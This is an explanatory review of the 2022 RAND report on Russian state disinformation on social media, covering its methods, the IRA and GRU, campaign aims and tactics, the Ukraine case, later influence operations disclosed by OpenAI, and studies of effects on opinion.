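# The RAND report "Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media" (2022)

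## What is the report, and what is it based on?

*Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media* (2022) is a study of how the Russian state and its helpers use social media to mislead people abroad, and what the U.S. armed forces could do about it. Elina Treyger, Joe Cheravitch and Raphael S. Cohen wrote it at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. The subject became public in January 2017, when U.S. intelligence agencies announced that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Fake social media accounts were a core part of that interference. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St. Petersburg company that paid people to post under false names, ran many of them, and officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran others.

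Treyger and colleagues are less alarmed by Russian disinformation than some of the press was. They describe a modestly funded, loosely organised Russian apparatus that still reaches large audiences, and they consider its effect on votes or policy in Western countries largely unknown.

### Sponsor, series and dates

The Air Force Special Operations Command commissioned the work. RAND Project AIR FORCE, RAND's federally funded research centre for the Air Force, carried it out in fiscal year 2019 as part of a project on bringing psychological operations into the "joint force", the U.S. armed services acting together. The sponsor's interests explain some of the report's choice of topics, such as its separate treatment of campaigns against American soldiers, veterans and their families.

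The report is part of a series that has four volumes according to the prefaces. *Combating Foreign Disinformation on Social Media* (Cohen, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2021) brings together the findings of the whole project, although RAND's shop page for this overview advertises a series of five. Another volume covers China, and one on U.S. efforts to combat foreign disinformation is not publicly available. The Russia volume came out in 2022, after the overview and the China volume, which were published in July 2021 according to Overt Defense's *New RAND Studies Tackle Foreign Disinformation in the United States* (2021).

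Treyger and colleagues finished their research in September 2019, shared it with the Air Force in October and issued a draft on 13 November. RAND published the report in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February. Although the preface has a notice that the report had not been revised since the research ended, someone evidently updated parts of the text before publication. It cites a January 2020 article on the Internet Research Agency's influence on American Twitter users, a figure for Russian state-media budgets "as of late 2020", the 2020 membership of a European centre for countering hybrid threats and, in a footnote, a RAND study from 2021. The interviews and nearly all the cases stop in 2019, so "recent" and "ongoing" are best read as descriptions of that year.

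The authors knew the field. Treyger had written *Countering Russian Social Media Influence* (2018) with Elizabeth Bodine-Baron, Todd Helmus and Andrew Radin, and she also co-wrote the 2021 RAND study cited in that footnote, which is about Russian information efforts in Europe. Cohen had written *Russia's Hostile Measures in Europe* (2019) with Radin and is the lead author of the series overview, which Cheravitch also worked on.

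### How the authors worked

In their overview, Cohen and colleagues count more than 150 interviews across the series and state that the team did no technical analysis of its own to identify or expose disinformation. Other groups had already published such analyses, and the RAND team wanted to complement them with a broader look at the threat and the response. Cohen and colleagues also concede that proving a campaign worked, if it can be proved at all, would probably take a more technical and quantitative approach than theirs.

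For the Russia volume, Treyger and colleagues read official strategy documents, leaders' speeches and many articles in Russian military journals to learn how Russians think about social media. To learn what Russian operators do, they relied on investigations by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, by private groups such as Bellingcat, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensics Lab and Ukraine's StopFake, and by the press. They also conducted unstructured interviews with specialists, all anonymous.

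The report includes a case study of Ukraine because the country had been a leading target of Russian efforts and because the fighting there from 2014 made it possible to study disinformation in an actual war. Members of the team went to Kyiv and spoke to officials from all the major state bodies involved in the response, as well as activists, technology firms and researchers. Almost all of these conversations took place in March 2019, according to the report's notes.

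Anonymity protects the report's expert sources but makes their claims hard to assess. Several claims in the Ukraine chapter rest on notes that give only "Ukraine media expert" and the date 8 March 2019. These include claims that Russian messages accused volunteer fighters of abandoning their positions at Ilovaisk and Debaltseve, and that one rumour was that the defence minister had bought a $23 million house. The claims are plausible, but a reader can't tell how the expert knew.

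A larger limit is that Treyger and colleagues could include only operations that somebody had discovered and made public, or that an interviewee described to them. They also warn that the cases major newspapers choose to investigate may not be typical of Russian activity. They drew on smaller and foreign outlets to correct for this, which helps, but it doesn't add operations that nobody has discovered. They quote Bret Schafer of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that tracks Russian accounts, who said that much of the activity aimed at soldiers probably takes place in closed Facebook groups. Nobody knows what happens there, he said, because Facebook does not share those groups with researchers. There is no particular reason to think that undetected operations resemble the ones investigators caught.

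The report concentrates on Russian activity against the United States and Europe, so it is a poor guide to Russian campaigns in other regions, such as Africa or Latin America. It also relies substantially on earlier RAND research throughout, so agreement between this report and those earlier studies is not independent confirmation.

### What counts as disinformation

"Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media" takes its definition of disinformation from a 1984 book on Soviet methods by Richard Shultz and Roy Godson, which defines it as false, incomplete or misleading information that someone passes, feeds or confirms to a target person, group or country. Because the definition includes incomplete information, a true but selective story can qualify. In the overview, Cohen and colleagues widen the term further to include accurate information from a false source, such as a state agency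 posing as a private local citizen.

Treyger and colleagues borrow a definition of propaganda as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape people's perceptions and direct their behaviour in the propagandist's interest. Propaganda can be free of falsehoods. The Russian term "information confrontation" is the broadest of the three and covers all hostile activity that uses information as a tool, a target or a domain of operations, in peace and war. Russian theorists divide it into an information-technical side, aimed at the systems that collect and transmit data, and an information-psychological side, aimed at soldiers and the population. Western militaries usually treat only the first as cyberwarfare.

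The report applies these definitions loosely, because it is often debatable whether a post is "truly" disinformation and because a strict definition would cover only part of some operations. In a hack-and-leak, the standard example, Russian officers break into a politician's email, which is a cyberattack, and then release the contents, which may or may not be altered, through fake personas on social media. A study limited to false statements would miss much of this. The report also uses "social media" broadly, to include Facebook, Twitter, blogs, encrypted messaging apps and, occasionally, the comment sections of ordinary websites.

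This is a sensible way to describe what Russian operators do, but it is less useful for measuring their activity. "Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media" concludes that its estimates of staff and budgets cannot separate the technical side from the psychological, and its figures for state media include ordinary television.

### Social media as a threat

Russian military writers were slow to pay attention to the internet. Treyger and colleagues found that a 1999 GRU textbook on psychological warfare referred to television frequently but to the internet only twice. The same book describes a mythical "virus666", which supposedly used colours and frame rates to hypnotise computer users or bring them near death.

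From the 1990s on, these writers believed that the West was waging an information war against Russia and controlled the means to win it. Putin publicly called the internet a "CIA project". The colour revolutions seemed to confirm this view. In the early 2000s, these mass protests brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and elsewhere in the former Soviet Union. Officials in Moscow came to see them as American operations, and many military authors said Western governments had used the internet to organise the crowds.

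The Arab Spring of 2011 and the Moscow protests of 2011–2012 did more than anything else to make Russia see social media in particular as a security threat. The Moscow protests followed a parliamentary election that many Russians thought fraudulent, and they were the greatest challenge to the regime since Putin first became president. Putin and many officers blamed Western intelligence services and the U.S. military's psychological operations units. In 2013, an officer named A. Bobrov argued that Arab security services had failed to stop inflammatory messages during the Arab revolts because the servers were in the United States, under the control of American special services. As late as 2019, a Russian military newspaper described the British Army's 77th Brigade, a unit that works with social media, in similar terms and warned that such threats could be more destructive than the tank breakthroughs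 of the past.

### Social media as a weapon

The same literature contains much admiration. In 1999 a GRU psychological operations officer was impressed by NATO's use in Yugoslavia of Commando Solo, an American transport aircraft that broadcasts radio and television. Twenty years later, the RAND team warned its sponsor to be careful about where it sends that aircraft. Other writers praised the Yugoslav hackers who attacked U.S. military networks, because a weaker side had found a way to hurt a stronger one.

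Disinformation appealed to Russia's leaders because they knew they could not match American conventional forces. Putin said in 2006 that Russia's answers to other countries' rearmament would have to be asymmetric and less expensive. Russia won the 2008 war with Georgia militarily, but Russian observers thought the Georgians had persuaded foreign audiences that Russia was the aggressor. One colonel, however, thought South Ossetians who described Georgian atrocities on forums and blogs had done better than official spokesmen, and he wrote of new "mass information armies".

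Treyger and colleagues find that Russian experts had made social media part of the arsenal by the time of the Ukraine conflict in 2014. They draw several reasons from the military writings. Operations require little money or staff, can reach many people, and allow operators to react in real time where they have no physical presence. Outsiders struggle to tell a state operation from ordinary chatter, so the state can deny it. Some writers also believed that combining images, sound and text affects emotions more strongly than traditional media do. Andrey Kartapolov, a senior officer who later rose to a prominent post in this field, added in 2015 that such operations can affect people before they notice any attempt to influence them, and might even make armed conflict unnecessary.

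### The Gerasimov speech and the problem of inference

Western commentators often skip this literature and go straight to a 2013 speech on the lessons of the Arab Spring by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff. Gerasimov said that thriving states could quickly sink into chaos and civil war under foreign intervention, and he stressed the use of information networks to influence both governments and populations. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, called these ideas the "Gerasimov doctrine", and other writers began using the phrase as the name of a Russian master plan for a new kind of war. In 2018 Galeotti apologized in *Foreign Policy* for coining the phrase.

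Treyger and colleagues agree with Galeotti's later view that Gerasimov was describing what he thought the West was doing to others, and what Russia must learn to defend itself against. Gerasimov's later remarks fit this reading. In 2016 he called colour revolutions the main means of hybrid warfare and defined them as changes of government that outsiders organise, partly through the internet.

The correction is sound, but it can be taken too far. Russia did have a published military doctrine, and the 2010 version gave information confrontation a growing role in achieving political goals without force. Fear of attack can also motivate offensive action. A Russian academic wrote that same year that the side that only defends itself in information confrontation loses. By 2016, a group of General Staff officers was arguing that talks with the United States would be possible only once Russia had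 shown an equal "information potential".

The dispute over one speech reflects a problem that affects the whole chapter, as "Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media" acknowledges. Russian military experts often avoid stating in public what Russia does or should do. They discuss information confrontation in the abstract, or they discuss American methods, and the reader has to infer the rest. For example, an officer who publishes an article on how American units stir up revolts through Facebook may believe it and be afraid, may be recommending the method to his own superiors while appearing only to describe the enemy's, or may want a larger budget for his department. The article alone is rarely enough to establish his motive. The report suggests that the wish for a larger budget may also lie behind some Russian boasts of success.

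Some of the evidence is better than this. In 2015 an analyst in a prominent Russian military journal wrote outright that the army was "learning to wield these weapons". Other parts are weaker than they look. The argument from low cost and deniability appears in a 2001 Russian article, but that article summarises the views of American military experts. One of the sources for the list of social media's advantages is a 2005 article about the internet, written when social media hardly existed. Treyger and colleagues date the Russian embrace of social media as an offensive weapon to the early 2000s, but the pre-2008 writings they cite for this deal with websites, hacking and broadcasting.

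*Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media* infers that Russia expanded its activity outside the former Soviet Union partly in response to the Western reaction to the conflict in Ukraine. The inference rests mainly on timing, since this activity grew most sharply in 2014, and other facts in the report complicate it. The Internet Research Agency began low-level work in English in about 2013. According to a *Time* article cited in the report, about a year after his 2012 re-election Putin told the head of the GRU to adapt wartime psychological tools for use in elections. If these dates are right, the conflict may well explain why the activity grew so fast, but not why it started.

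## Who runs the campaigns, and how do they work?

The IRA and the GRU are the best-known Russian operators, but Treyger and colleagues describe many other people and organisations, and sort them all by closeness to the state. State actors, such as the GRU, are formally part of the government. State-affiliated actors, such as the IRA and the state-funded international broadcaster RT, routinely take direction from the government without belonging to it. Unaffiliated actors work on their own initiative and may occasionally coordinate with officials. The Siberian Network Brigade, a group of students in Tomsk who flooded pro-Chechen websites with traffic during the Second Chechen War, apparently started without guidance from the state.

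Actors of any kind can work openly or in disguise. The foreign ministry posts under its own name, while the GRU released stolen documents through a front website called DCLeaks. Some do both. Sputnik, a state news agency, publishes openly in many languages, but in January 2019 Facebook removed 364 pages that Sputnik had secretly set up, mostly for audiences in the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe.

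These labels depend on what investigators have found. From 2014, Baltnews, a group of news sites in the Baltic states, presented itself as independent, until journalists tied it in 2018 to Rossiya Segodnya, the state company that also runs Sputnik. Under the RAND scheme, Baltnews then moved from "unaffiliated" to "state-affiliated", although nothing about the sites had changed. The scheme also depends on motive. It includes people who spread pro-Kremlin content to help Moscow or win its favour, but not those who do so entirely for their own reasons. This distinction helps avoid blaming Russia for other people's opinions, but it is hard to apply because outside observers usually see only the posts, not the motives behind them.

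### How tightly does Moscow control them?

"Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media" describes the campaigns as not very centralized. It quotes Galeotti, who thinks most ventures come from individuals guided by "their sense of the Kremlin's desires rather than any detailed master plan". Within the government, the GRU became a key agency for psychological operations online after the 2008 war with Georgia. The FSB, the main domestic security service, and the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, probably play smaller parts, though the evidence on both is thin. The agencies compete fiercely for Putin's approval. Editors at state media get spoken guidance from the Kremlin on which themes to cover, but it is unclear how often the Kremlin directs a particular social media operation.

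The IRA is a similar case. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Putin, reportedly founded it without instructions from the Kremlin. According to a 2018 U.S. indictment, its top manager was in frequent contact with Prigozhin about Project Lakhta, the company's campaign to interfere in American politics. U.S. intelligence agencies were highly confident that Putin personally ordered the interference in the 2016 election, but Treyger and colleagues call the link between Putin and the IRA's daily work obscure.

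*Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media* argues that the loose organisation of these campaigns is "largely intentional", because it lets Putin attribute an operation to patriotic Russians and deny any part in it. He did roughly that in 2017, when he suggested that patriotic hackers might have acted against people who "say bad things about Russia". This shows that the arrangement is useful to him, but not that he designed it. Rival agencies and businessmen seeking favour would probably produce much the same arrangement without anyone planning it.

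Some evidence points to coordination below the level of the Kremlin. New Knowledge, a cybersecurity firm with access to data on the IRA's accounts, noticed that the accounts promoted WikiLeaks and its founder, Julian Assange, a few days before releases of documents that GRU hackers had stolen. The firm inferred that someone had told the IRA to do this. In another case, an IRA account published a tribute to Russian diplomats and said it had the foreign ministry's support. Several official accounts, including that of the embassy in South Africa, appeared to confirm this.

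The WikiLeaks inference rests on timing, however, and other episodes from the same period look uncoordinated. The GRU, the IRA and APT29, a hacking group that most analysts link to the SVR, all targeted the 2016 election, and their operations sometimes overlapped and duplicated each other. In Germany that year, social media accounts spread an invented story that migrants had raped a Russian-German girl called Lisa. Russian media repeated it, and then Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov cited it. Galeotti thinks the government was only exploiting a story that had started without it, though the sequence can look planned. All of these cases would be consistent with actors who mostly improvise and occasionally cooperate.

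### Staff and money

Nobody outside Russia knows how many people do this work. Bellingcat and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, looked up cars registered to the headquarters of Unit 26165, a GRU hacking unit, and estimated that up to 305 people worked there. Estimates for the IRA range from about 250 employees early on to more than 1,000 later, with around 80 on the English-language team. Fast growth may explain part of the difference.

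The financial figures are somewhat better. Project Lakhta had a budget of about $12 million a year in 2016 and 2017, and more than $10 million in the first half of 2018. Treyger and colleagues estimate that Russia spent less than $500 million a year on RT, Sputnik and the IRA together. By comparison, the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, spent about $794 million in 2017.

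The $500 million figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical year's total. The total approaches $500 million only if it includes the $370 million set aside for RT in a draft budget for 2020. With an earlier U.S. intelligence estimate of $190 million a year for RT, the total would be a little over $300 million.

The report calls such comparisons "not wholly informative". Both totals include much ordinary broadcasting, and the American agency's job is to run transparent news services. As far as the authors knew, the United States did not run offensive campaigns on social media, so they had no American figure to compare with Project Lakhta's. They still think the gap matters, because Russian officials see similar numbers and conclude that they are behind. A Russian security company with the defence ministry among its clients claimed that the United States had 9,000 "cybertroops" and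 $7 billion to spend on them, against Russia's 1,000 and $300 million. It is unclear how the company reached these figures, but the Russian press gave the claim a lot of attention.

Much of this activity is extremely cheap. The IRA spent only about $74,000 on Facebook advertising to influence the U.S. election. A GRU campaign to promote Russia's view of the Second World War reached some 213,000 viewers with $280 of advertisements. In 2018, researchers paid Russian operators $250 to attack a website the researchers had built. Within two weeks, the operators had published 730 tweets from 25 accounts, along with 100 posts on forums and blogs.

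### What the campaigns are for

Treyger and colleagues identify four aims, which often overlap. One is to support military action. When Russian forces seized three Ukrainian ships near the Kerch Strait in November 2018, GRU psychological operations units sent text messages to Ukrainian servicemen.

Another aim is to defend Russian foreign policy, often by creating confusion. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, an EU team that tracks pro-Kremlin media counted more than 40 different explanations of the crime, many of which contradicted each other. This makes sense if the purpose is to convince people that nobody can know the truth, rather than to persuade them of a particular story.

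Russian actors also try to sway elections and referendums. In 2017 they probably hacked Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France, and the campaign's files then appeared on several websites and spread on Twitter. The fourth aim is to deepen divisions in Western countries, whether or not a vote is coming up. The IRA made more YouTube videos about Black Lives Matter and police brutality than about any other subject, while other IRA accounts courted Texan secessionists. IRA staff had instructions to "effectively aggravate the conflict between minorities and the rest of the population".

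These aims can be hard to separate. Before the 2016 Dutch referendum on an agreement between the EU and Ukraine, a video appeared on YouTube in which supposed members of Azov, a far-right Ukrainian battalion, threatened terrorist attacks if the Dutch voted no. Bellingcat concluded that the video was most likely the IRA's work. The RAND report lists the referendum under particular outcomes but discusses the video as an attempt to divide Western institutions, though the video plausibly served both aims.

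The report treats election interference and stirring up divisions as the more aggressive uses of social media. The other two aims look more like military deception and public diplomacy.

### The methods

Russian operators spread their work across many platforms. Secondary Infektion, an operation that the Digital Forensics Lab attributes to Russian intelligence, used dozens of fake accounts on 30 platforms and published in nine languages. Most of the accounts posted only once, which protected the operators but left the accounts with hardly any followers.

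Other false identities last for years. GRU officers invented a freelance journalist called Alice Donovan, placed dozens of articles under her name in different outlets, and used the persona on social media to promote DCLeaks. The IRA ran @TEN_GOP, a busy Twitter account that posed as a voice of Tennessee Republicans.

The operators often care more about volume than plausibility. Automated accounts produce much of the material, especially on Twitter, but state media contribute too. The Digital Forensics Lab found that two out of three articles about the Skripal poisoning shared on four large platforms during one week in 2018 came from Kremlin-funded outlets.

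Facebook's advertising tools made precise targeting easy. To fill a rally for miners, the IRA aimed one advertisement at people aged 18 to 65 in parts of Pennsylvania whose profiles listed their job as coal miner and showed an interest in "Donald Trump for President". Trolls also go after individuals, usually critics of Russia. One target was the Finnish journalist Jessikka Aro.

The operators often spread useful material that local people have already written instead of inventing their own. For example, Russian accounts helped spread an American pharmaceutical executive's allegation that Hillary Clinton had Parkinson's disease. This makes a campaign especially hard to attribute to Russia, because the original author is a real person with no connection to the country.

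Some campaigns also try to organise events offline. Heart of Texas, a popular Facebook group that the IRA ran, organised a rally to "Stop Islamization of Texas". Other IRA staff tried to arrange an anti-Trump flash mob at the White House.

### American soldiers, veterans and their families

The sponsor had a particular interest in this audience, and Treyger and colleagues find that Russian actors had targeted it since at least 2013. In 2015 the "Cyber Caliphate", which claimed to act for the Islamic State, sent death threats to several military wives on Facebook and Twitter. It also hijacked the account of a charity for military spouses and used it to threaten others. The Associated Press later found the women on a target list belonging to the GRU's hackers. Treyger and colleagues think the purpose was to exaggerate the threat from the Islamic State, and perhaps to draw attention away from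 Ukraine.

That attribution is fairly strong, as intelligence services in at least three Western countries also link the Cyber Caliphate to Russia. But in March 2015 another group ran a very similar-looking operation, publishing the names, photographs and addresses of 100 American service members. According to the report, this group probably did belong to the Islamic State.

Hacking is a large part of these campaigns. In 2015 the GRU's hackers tried to trick thousands of people outside the former Soviet Union into giving up their passwords. A security mistake by the hackers revealed the targets, 41 percent of whom were current or former members of the military. In 2017 American counterintelligence officials reportedly concluded that Russian hackers had targeted 10,000 Defense Department employees with Twitter messages that carried malware. The hackers matched the messages to each person's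 interests, such as sport or the Oscars. "Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media" warns that someone could take over many genuine military accounts and use them all at once to broadcast a false alarm.

Propaganda also reached the same audience in other ways. IRA accounts posed as veterans, and one of the IRA's five most successful Facebook posts set veterans against immigrants. *Veterans Today*, an American website that promotes conspiracy theories, began publishing material from a Russian government-sponsored journal in 2013. Alice Donovan, an invented persona, later wrote for the site too, criticizing Turkey after it shot down a Russian military aircraft.

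### Eastern Ukraine, 2014–2015

Russia used these methods most fully in Ukraine, where conditions were unusually favourable. Many Ukrainians used VKontakte (VK) and Odnoklassniki, two Russian social networks. Ukrainian and Russian officers had trained together before 2014 and belonged to the same online groups, usually under pseudonyms, so a Russian operative could take part without attracting notice.

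Some of the disinformation was aimed at foreign audiences. During the annexation of Crimea, the GRU ran fake accounts of ordinary Crimeans who welcomed the Russians, and Russia stressed that it had taken the peninsula without firing a shot. Western media also called the takeover bloodless, although a few people died. Websites promoting "Novorossiya", a historical Russian name for parts of eastern Ukraine, were online before the separatists there declared independence, which suggests that somebody had prepared them in advance.

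Other messages, meant to frighten the Ukrainian public, claimed that the army was collapsing and that Kyiv would soon come under attack. These claims were easier to believe because parts of the Ukrainian government were giving out different casualty figures.

The campaigns targeted soldiers at the front most personally. Russian reconnaissance groups sabotaged Ukrainian television and radio stations, so the troops often had only Russian channels to watch. Soldiers also received text messages such as "you are about to die. Go home". Some messages appeared to come from relatives or fellow soldiers, and the senders seem to have used personal data that Russia had collected earlier. Mistakes in the local mixture of Ukrainian and Russian sometimes exposed the senders.

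In one example, messages of this kind prepared the way for an artillery strike. Soldiers received a text saying that they were "surrounded and abandoned". Minutes later, their families received one saying that their son had died in action, and many called or texted him at once. The soldiers then got a message telling them to "retreat and live", before artillery hit the place where Russian forces had detected a large group of mobile phones. The false news of a death caused panic at home and made the soldiers' phones active at a time Russian forces had chosen.

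Treyger and colleagues take this sequence from a 2018 article by Liam Collins, an American colonel who directed the Modern War Institute at West Point. The passage they quote includes no place, date, unit or indication of how often this happened. Each step is plausible, and Ukrainian commanders were worried enough about phone tracking to ban mobile phones at the front. Still, one officer's description is weak evidence that the full sequence was a regular Russian tactic. The sequence is also more an example of electronic warfare by text message than of disinformation on social media. The report's broader conclusion, that disinformation may be part of ordinary military operations in wartime, doesn't depend on this example, because the other messages to soldiers are better supported.

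### The forecasts, and what followed

Treyger and colleagues expected Russia to keep most of its goals and targets but change its techniques. They predicted better malware, and more use of AI and harvested personal data to aim messages precisely. They also worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio or video recordings. Because debunking takes time, a deepfake released on the eve of an election or a NATO exercise could do damage before anyone corrected it.

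The report also predicted that campaigns would more often evade page removals and use real local people with a long history online. Neither tactic requires advanced technology. After Facebook removed the IRA's Black Matters page, the IRA opened a new one called BM, with more cheerful content and links that led readers away from Facebook. Ukraine's security service had already reported a Russian agent's confession about a scheme to pay Ukrainians for access to their personal Facebook pages before the 2019 presidential election.

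*Russian Disinformation Efforts on Social Media* was right that the activity would continue. SiliconANGLE's *How Kremlin-backed social media campaigns continue to spread disinformation* (2023) describes a ten-language study by the nonprofit Reset for the European Commission. Reset found that the audience and reach of Kremlin-aligned accounts grew substantially across Europe during 2022, the first year of the full-scale war.

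The organisations behind the activity changed more than forecast. Prigozhin led a brief mutiny in June 2023, his media group closed within days, and he died in a plane crash that August. The newsletter writer Olga Lautman notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) that the SVR has reportedly taken over a large influence network he used to run. If so, the SVR, which has a minor role in the RAND report, has become much more important.

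Contractors took on some of the work. The best-known is the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company involved in "Doppelganger", a campaign that copied the websites of real Western news outlets and filled the copies with pro-Russian articles. When the U.S. Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains in September 2024, it alleged that the Russian Presidential Administration had directed the companies involved. That would be closer supervision than Treyger and colleagues could document for the IRA, and the allegation is some evidence against their view that control was loose, at least for the later period.

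Commercial firms may be behind other operations too. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain that looked like the work of a marketing company. Its operators returned after OpenAI first exposed them in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), they used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators and apparently made the videos with other companies' tools.

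The forecasts about AI covered targeting and deepfakes but not machine-written text, which is central to the cases OpenAI has since disclosed. In August 2026 the company described a group of users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), they had ChatGPT write social media posts and told it to remove any linguistic trace of Russian. The institute itself relied little on ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", evidently because a translation program had failed to translate the Slavic word for "traffic light".

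A second disclosure followed on 8 October 2026, when OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark", after one of the operators' fake identities. The operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of their activity also appeared to target domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents, but they seem to have used it mostly for office work, largely writing reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

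These cases fit a pattern that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) had described in February, in which operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and fake accounts. But OpenAI can directly observe only what people do with its own models. An operator who made deepfakes with other software might never appear in its reports, so those reports are weak evidence that the fear of deepfakes was exaggerated.

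The prediction about local people has proved more accurate. iiab.live's *Russian disinformation*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so not a strong source, states that the IRA later worked through activists at a Ghanaian human rights organisation to reach Black Americans. Dark Clark is a clearer example. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that its operators set up a fake "Social Research Center" and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. The staff apparently did not know who employed them, and much of what the centre published was their own original research.

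## What does the evidence show about the effects?

Treyger and colleagues see little evidence that Russian messages changed votes, policy or public opinion in Western countries, even though the messages reached large audiences. They think the messages "almost certainly" had their greatest impact in Ukraine, because Russia combined them with military force there.

The judgement about Ukraine is plausible, but it isn't based on measured effects. The case study describes what Russian operators sent in much more detail than what the recipients then did. Some of the team's interviewees in Kyiv were sceptical about Russia's earlier campaigns, which had promoted Soviet nostalgia and Slavic brotherhood for years before 2014. Few Ukrainian observers thought these campaigns had worked particularly well.

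### Why reach is not impact

Reach is the number of people who see a message, and impact is how the message changes their beliefs or behaviour. Platforms count views automatically, but there is no automatic count of how many people changed their minds.

The advertising figures for the GRU's $280 campaign about the Second World War don't show how many of its 213,000 viewers, if any, changed their minds. The campaign cost roughly 0.13 cents per viewer. If it persuaded one viewer in a thousand, the GRU paid about $1.30 for each person persuaded. If it persuaded one in 100,000, the GRU reached two people at $140 each.

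View counts also include many views of apolitical material. RT estimated that its YouTube videos received more than 800 million views between about 2005 and 2012, more than the BBC's or CNN's, but apolitical clickbait seems to have attracted much of that audience. PoliteMelanie, a Twitter account associated with the IRA, gained 25,000 followers in six months and more than 125,000 retweets. Many of its posts were also apolitical, probably to win people's trust. A propagandist could use such an audience later, but its size doesn't show that anyone has changed their politics.

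Claims about American soldiers have the same weakness. One expert said Russia had "won over a huge base of support" among enlisted personnel, and Philip Breedlove, a former NATO commander, called Russian activity aimed at military and other audiences "quite astronomical". Breedlove was describing the scale of the activity, not its effect. Treyger and colleagues take the threat to soldiers seriously but consider the impact unknown.

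Even reach can be hard to establish. Two groups studied Russia's part in the Twitter debate before the 2016 Brexit referendum and reached apparently opposite conclusions. The communications agency 89up found that RT and Sputnik "won the Twitter war" because they were more popular than other pro-Leave groups. Oxford University's Computational Propaganda Research Project found that Russian activity contributed relatively little to the overall conversation. Both could be right, because 89up compared the Russian outlets with campaign groups, while the Oxford researchers compared Russian activity with the whole debate. Neither comparison shows how many people voted differently because of Russian activity.

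Very low reach suggests little effect, since a message that nobody sees can't persuade anyone. The Digital Forensics Lab found that almost none of the stories from Secondary Infektion, which used dozens of mostly single-use accounts, had attracted significant attention. Treyger and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure.

### Television in Ukraine and tweets in America

In 2016, Theodore Gerber and Jane Zavisca found an association in the former Soviet Union between watching Russian television and holding pro-Russian opinions. The programmes may have persuaded viewers, but people who already sympathise with Russia are also more likely to choose Russian channels, and the association alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Polls showing strong support for Russian narratives in parts of central Europe are harder still to interpret, because populism, political polarisation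 and distrust of professional media can produce the same opinions without Russian influence.

Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas avoided this problem in their 2018 study of Ukraine by using differences in reception of Russian analogue television, which depend partly on terrain and not on what viewers want to watch. They found that Russian television substantially increased average support for pro-Russian parties and candidates in Ukraine's 2014 elections. The effect was largest among voters who already leaned towards Russia, and there were signs that the broadcasts backfired among strongly pro-Western voters.

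This study is the best evidence of persuasion that Treyger and colleagues cite. They also say there are no natural experiments to isolate the causes of people's opinions, which is too sweeping, since this study is nearly one. But it covers television in a country where many people already followed Russian media and understood Russian, so we can learn little from it about whether a tweet from someone posing as a Tennessee Republican can change an American's vote.

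On the effects, the RAND report cites a 2020 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who followed 1,239 American Twitter users for a month in late 2017. They found that interacting with accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that the study is limited because its data covered only one month, a year after the presidential election, when Twitter had already removed many of the Russian accounts.

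In 2017, Lucan Way and Adam Casey studied Russian intervention in foreign elections since 1991. They found "little evidence thus far" that Russia had had much impact on Western democracies. This weighs against the more dramatic claims, but election results have many causes, so a comparison of results could easily miss a small effect.

### The 2016 election on Twitter

Eady and colleagues had much better data on the 2016 election than anyone had when the RAND team finished its research. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details. It questioned them three times between April 2016 and the eve of the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected the roughly 1.2 billion posts sent in the eight months before the election by accounts the respondents followed, and looked among them for posts from accounts that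 Twitter had identified as Russian.

About 63 percent of the respondents had at least one post from a Russian account in their timelines, which suggests a total of around 32 million American users. But 1 percent of the respondents accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to Russian posts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about four Russian posts a day in their timelines (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

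Most of the exposure came through retweets by ordinary users, so people could see a Russian account's posts without following it. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. This made the most exposed people poor targets for a campaign to help Donald Trump, since they were already likely to support him.

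Eady and colleagues looked for persuasion by measuring how each person's answers changed during the campaign. This removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong attachment to one party. Respondents gave their views on eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border, on scales from 0 to 100. They also placed Trump and Hillary Clinton on the same scales, to show whether exposure made the candidates seem further apart.

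Exposure to the Russian disinformation made no detectable difference to people's own positions or to perceived polarisation. The estimated relationships averaged about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary.) Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none, so the researchers also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations, which excludes large changes of opinion but not very small ones.

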